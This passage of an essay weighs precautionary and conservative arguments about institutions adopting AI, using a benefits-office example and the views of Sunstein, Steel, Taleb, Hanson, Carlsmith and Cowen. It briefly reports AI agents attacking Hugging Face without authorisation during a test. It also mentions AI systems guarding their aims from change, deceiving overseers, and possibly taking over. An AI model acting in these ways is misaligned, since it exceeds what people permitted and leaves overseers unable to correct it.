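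A conservative who thinks AI may prove untrustworthy therefore has the strongest case before adoption, and should not count on the same principles to support reversing it. She could try to keep the burden of proof on AI after its introduction. For example, the ministry could adopt the system for five years, after which the system's authority would end unless regular comparisons showed that it still did better than human caseworkers. The office would have to keep some caseworkers to make the comparisons and to take over if the system's authority ended. The supplier would also charge more, since its contract might end after five years. The longer everyone had relied on the system, the harder it would be for a minister to let its authority lapse.

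## Does a new kind of intelligence call for more caution than a new tool?

A conservative presumption puts the burden of proof on anyone proposing a large change to a working institution. A ministry that replaced its caseworkers with a simple points formula would have to justify the change as much as one that replaced them with AI. AI calls for extra caution only if it differs from other tools in ways that make its failures worse or harder to correct. There are three main candidates for such a difference.

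### How AI might differ from other tools

**It can act on its own aims.** A car with bad brakes is dangerous, but it can't act to prevent its own repair. An AI agent works out its own steps towards a goal, and it may choose steps that its users would have forbidden. This is already partly true in 2026, since nobody had authorised OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, although they did so during a test that people had set up. There is much less evidence that AI systems have lasting aims that they pursue across tasks and protect from being changed. Most of that evidence comes from experiments that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour.

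**An AI system can take over the judgement people would use to assess it.** A navigator who doubts her GPS can check it against the stars. If the benefits office lets an AI system decide claims, answer appeals and review a sample of its own decisions, the staff have nothing independent to compare its decisions with. The Post Office's circular defence of Horizon came close to this, but Horizon only supplied the figures, and people still made the judgements, though they made them badly.

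AI can also judge work, and in 2026 it does so in some places, such as when developers use one model to grade another's answers. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions had also given up some of their judgement without meaning to. Most institutions still employ people who could assess the work unaided, so a society in which nobody could is only a forecast.

**Its failures may be ruinous**, meaning that nobody could recover from them. A wrongful refusal can already ruin a family, but no AI failure has yet ruined a society. Even Amodei's warning after the Hugging Face attack was about more capable agents, so the danger comes mainly from systems that people expect in the future. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses also carry this danger. However, the other two differences would make ruin more likely with AI, because people might not notice what a system was doing until they could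 no longer stop it.

### The weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle

People who want to restrict a technology before the evidence is complete often invoke the precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to cases like asbestos, where regulators disregarded the danger because nobody had proved a link with lung disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

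The weak form appears in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It isn't limited to serious or irreversible damage, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

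In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form of the principle and rejects the strong one. He agrees that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves very serious attention, and he suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. A ministry could apply this to an AI system by studying a first complaint of bias, publishing its findings if it finds more cases, and suspending the system if the cases form a pattern.

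Sunstein takes the strong form of the precautionary principle to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it would forbid a hospital from adopting an AI system that reads scans, because the system might miss tumours. It would also forbid the hospital from carrying on without the system, because tired radiologists might miss them too.

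He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, worry more about unfamiliar hazards than about larger familiar ones, and imagine that nature is harmless. People may treat the human caseworkers in a benefits office as the harmless default in much the same way, a tendency closely related to status quo bias.

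### Can the strong form be rescued?

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form as a rule about who has to do the research. Sachs argues that shifting the burden of proof makes it clear to firms that they must investigate the risks of what they sell. The rule suits AI because the supplier usually knows far more about a model than the benefits office does.

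As Sunstein points out, much depends on what the supplier has to prove. Nobody can prove that an AI system will never fail, but a supplier could show that its system wrongly refused fewer than one claim in 1,000 during a supervised trial. The office could then go ahead, so the rule would not paralyse anyone. It would also be much milder than the rule Sunstein attacked, because it allows some risk.

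The philosopher Daniel Steel has a more general answer. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, he builds each version of the principle from a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. For AI, one version might be:

- Harm condition: the system could cause a catastrophe.
- Knowledge condition: there is a scientifically plausible way for this to happen.
- Precaution: restrict the system.

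The precaution must also be proportional, which for Steel means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it can't also count against it (consistency), and that cheaper precautions must come first (efficiency).

This version doesn't apply to the hospital, because a missed tumour, though terrible for the patient, isn't a catastrophe in the intended sense. The hospital can weigh costs and benefits as usual. The version does apply to a model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. Restricting that model to vetted laboratories probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe, so this version supports the restriction. If vetting is enough, efficiency rules out a total ban.

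Steel's answer helps less with a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Opponents could say that a ban might itself lead to catastrophe, for instance by leaving people without AI's help against the next pandemic. If that danger is plausible enough to meet the knowledge condition, his version of the principle can't support the ban. Steel has shown that the principle needn't contradict itself, but people can still disagree about which catastrophes are plausible.

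### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defend the principle by limiting it to harm that could spread through a whole system and leave no way to recover. For local harm, however large, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A gambler who loses half his money can win it back, but one who loses everything cannot keep playing.

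They give two reasons for treating ruin differently. One is that small risks accumulate. If an action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, taking it once may seem reasonable. After 10,000 repetitions the chance of ruin is:

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

After 50,000, it is over 99%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

For AI, how strong this argument is depends on whether the risk falls over time. Suppose each new generation of models carries a 1% chance of ruin. After 20 generations the total risk is about 18%, and after 69 it passes one half. But if researchers halve the risk with every generation, the total never reaches 2%. A developer who answers the argument by saying that risk will fall has to show that safety is improving that fast.

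Their other reason is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. The same reasoning would count against almost any policy, because nearly all of them have some minute chance of contributing to human extinction, including a refusal to develop AI that might have stopped a pandemic. If both choices have infinite expected harm, comparing them gives no reason to prefer either, and Sunstein's objection applies again. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* also presents problems for versions of the principle that can overrule cost-benefit analysis.

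It is more sensible to treat ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, as the break-even rule does. The blogger Scott Alexander comes close to this on Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every technology has some chance of destroying the world, and that even the first vaccination had a tiny chance of creating a deadly germ. He also thinks a world where nobody ever tried to build AI would be depressing. But he argues that people should never stake everything they have, even on a very good bet. A society that tried ten technologies, each with even odds of going badly, would probably do well overall if it could survive the failures. If any failure would kill everyone, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 1 in 1,000.

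Classifying a technology as ruinous also takes judgement. Taleb and colleagues allow small amounts of nuclear power because the harm from an accident stays fairly local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops because the plants can spread and crossbreed. Two years later, a review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that food from such crops was less safe than other food. Taleb and colleagues would answer that past experience can't rule out ruin, since evidence of it would arrive too late. That is true, but it means no amount of safe use could change the classification.

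The distinction between local and systemic harm is still useful for AI. A faulty system at one benefits office does local harm. If most of a country's offices, banks and hospitals used the same model, one fault could affect them all at once, just as one disease can destroy a country's potatoes if farmers have all planted the same variety. Each office might have made a reasonable decision when it adopted the model, because no single adoption made the risk systemic.

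### Is fear of AI a kind of prejudice?

Robin Hanson, who also expects people to notice most AI problems in time, suspects that the fear has less to do with evidence. He recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people and concluded in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that they disagree mainly because some see AIs as more alien than others do. People who strongly favour their own nation or race tend to think badly of outsiders' motives and assume outsiders are all alike. Hanson thinks people who fear AI make the same mistake about machines, which they picture as selfish, deceptive and ready to unite against us.

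His main argument compares AIs with our own descendants:

1. Human values have changed enormously over history, and they will go on changing, probably faster, even without AI.
2. Later generations will grow more capable and take over from earlier ones, perhaps by deception or violence.
3. People don't demand control over their descendants' values in order to prevent this.
4. Developers will build early AIs to fill human roles, so these will share many of our values and habits and then change along with us.

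Conclusion: people who fear AIs much more than they fear their descendants are mostly being partial to their own kind.

Hanson also thinks that law and competition, rather than goodwill, keep the peace among people and powerful organisations today, and could do the same for AIs. He points out that people who have one of these worries about AI tend to have the others, and takes this as further evidence of partiality. A simpler explanation is that the worries support one another. Someone who concludes that AIs may be deceptive has good reason to expect trouble in overseeing them, whatever she feels about machines. Hanson accepts that causes can run in both directions, and that people may come to see AIs as alien because of differences they have noticed.

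The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that not all fear of difference is prejudice. If Bob enjoys murder and you don't, you are right to worry about Bob gaining power. Carlsmith also points out that many people who worry about AI don't mind that it runs on silicon, and would care if an AI suffered.

Carlsmith's most important objection is to the fourth premise. Training an AI to do a human job doesn't guarantee that it will have human values. An AI caseworker might be polite and accurate because its training rewarded politeness and accuracy, without caring about claimants. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting people if AIs held most of the military and physical power.

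Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the first premise. Human values may drift until our descendants create a world that we would find worthless, but if we care how the future turns out, that is a reason to worry about our descendants as well as about AI. Hanson might answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't set our values for us. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing.

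Each side concedes something to the other. Carlsmith shares Hanson's discomfort with trying to control what future minds will value, and he worries that people may treat AIs terribly. Hanson would support cheap precautions: training AI inside secure computer systems, letting people insure against robots taking most jobs, and holding owners liable if an AI suddenly improves itself and does great damage.

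Carlsmith has the stronger argument about evidence, because Hanson assumes much of what he needs to show about AIs' values. The comparison with descendants also ignores how slowly one generation replaces another. Older and younger caseworkers overlap for decades, which gives the older ones time to correct the younger ones and explain the reasons for the office's practices, whereas an AI system can take over the whole office's work in a weekend. Hanson's charge is fairer against someone who would refuse to use an AI even if it performed well and people could easily remove it.

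### Does not knowing the risk make it small?

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can predict where AI will lead. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argues that when the printing press was new, people had no real idea what it would bring. The press made possible both the scientific revolution and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, yet almost anyone replaying history would choose to have it. Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario as unlikely, including human extinction. He thinks people grow more pessimistic the longer they argue about AI, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated good future.

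He would still go ahead with AI because he thinks wars and new technologies will upset the present order anyway, and AI at least offers large benefits in return. He also fears that a pause would let China take the lead. He supports AI safety research and has funded some of it. But according to the summary of an interview in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks those who expect AI to destroy humanity need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power.

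Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten) that Cowen had reasoned from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. People wouldn't know what it was going to do, but they wouldn't conclude from this that it was safe.

Cowen might mean that new inventions almost never kill everyone, so the risk from AI must be tiny. Alexander answers that the estimate depends on which past events you count. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. But when a more intelligent species arose among our ancestors, he says, it wiped out the one before, which suggests near 100%. The second comparison is shaky, since extinctions among early humans had several possible causes and some of the species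 interbred. Still, it shows that there is no neutral way to get a starting estimate from history.

Or Cowen might mean that extinction is only one of many possible futures. But thinking of more alternatives doesn't reduce the danger. The starship is no safer because someone suggests that the aliens may be missionaries or may only want to trade.

Alexander says that someone with no information about a statement should give it a 50% probability. But "the aliens are traders", "the aliens are missionaries" and "the aliens are killers" can't all have a 50% probability, so this rule also depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. His own estimate at the time, a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, was a personal judgement.

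Cowen isn't as agnostic as he recommends, since he expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad. In *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) also predict unprecedented flourishing, along with a crisis about what it means to be a person. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, that includes whether they will be good. His doubts also apply better to some predictions than to others. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* points out that engineers can predict that a particular reactor design may melt down, even if nobody can predict what nuclear power will do to society.

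Uncertainty can raise the expected benefits of AI as well as the expected risks. Suppose an official thinks the chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. She should plan for about 5%, which is much higher than the lower figure. Likewise, if she thinks AI is equally likely to save 1,000 lives or 100,000, she should plan for about 50,000.

Ignorance alone therefore doesn't favour either side. The answer depends on what people would learn by waiting and how hard each choice would be to undo.

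Cowen is probably right that the world will keep changing, but a single institution has more choice than the world as a whole. The benefits office can keep its caseworkers while AI transforms everything around it. Cowen's argument about China is also mainly about developing AI rather than adopting it.

One problem with warnings is that people can repeat them forever. In a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagines someone warning a friend that 100 milligrams of a new drug may be unsafe, then 250, then 500. Each dose is harmless, so the friend laughs at the next warning, takes 1,000 and dies. The harmless doses didn't prove the earlier warnings wrong, because the claim was only that each dose might be dangerous. But someone who gives the same warning at every dose isn't much help in choosing one. She would be more useful if she said beforehand which test results would make her accept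 the next dose. Regulators could do the same before each extension of an AI system's powers.

### Which worries would apply to a human contractor too?

An outside company staffed entirely by people might offer to handle a benefits office's claims, but refuse to explain its decisions and demand unlimited access to the payment system. It might also insist that the office dismiss its caseworkers and let the company check its own work. A sensible minister would refuse, even though nobody at the company has an unfamiliar kind of mind, because she couldn't take back the power she handed over. She would have the same reason to refuse an AI system on those terms.

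This caution about irreversible delegation withstands Hanson's charge of partiality. Sunstein's objection doesn't apply to it, because it doesn't require the office to avoid every risk. The office could let AI decide many of its claims, as long as it limited what the system could do without approval and kept enough people who could judge the claims without AI.

Other worries would seem odd if raised about a human contractor. Suppose an AI system drafts letters to claimants, and caseworkers read each one before sending it and could go back to writing their own tomorrow. If the drafts are accurate and claimants understand them, the objection that machine writing feels eerie rests mostly on unfamiliarity.

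Some evidence suggests that people's caution about AI is more than a dislike of the unfamiliar. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 400 people online how comfortable they would be relying on AI for medical diagnosis and driverless cars. Social conservatives were slightly less comfortable, largely because they saw more risk. Social conservatism alone explained no more than 4% of the differences in comfort. In a further study, conservatives and liberals differed on tasks with serious consequences but not on trivial ones. People who simply disliked machine minds should have been wary of both, though trivial uses such as film recommendations were also more familiar. The surveys predate today's chatbots, and they help explain where the caution comes from but don't show whether it is justified.

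Unfamiliarity can also be a good reason for caution when it means a lack of evidence. A manager knows roughly what mistakes a new caseworker will make, because she has seen many beginners. If a trainee handles the hardest claims well, she can probably trust him with the easy ones. An AI system might decide the hard claims well and then misread a date in an unusual format, so she can infer less from a good test result about how it will do on other work. She has reason to test it for longer and on more kinds of claim than she would a person, though that reason should weaken as results come in.
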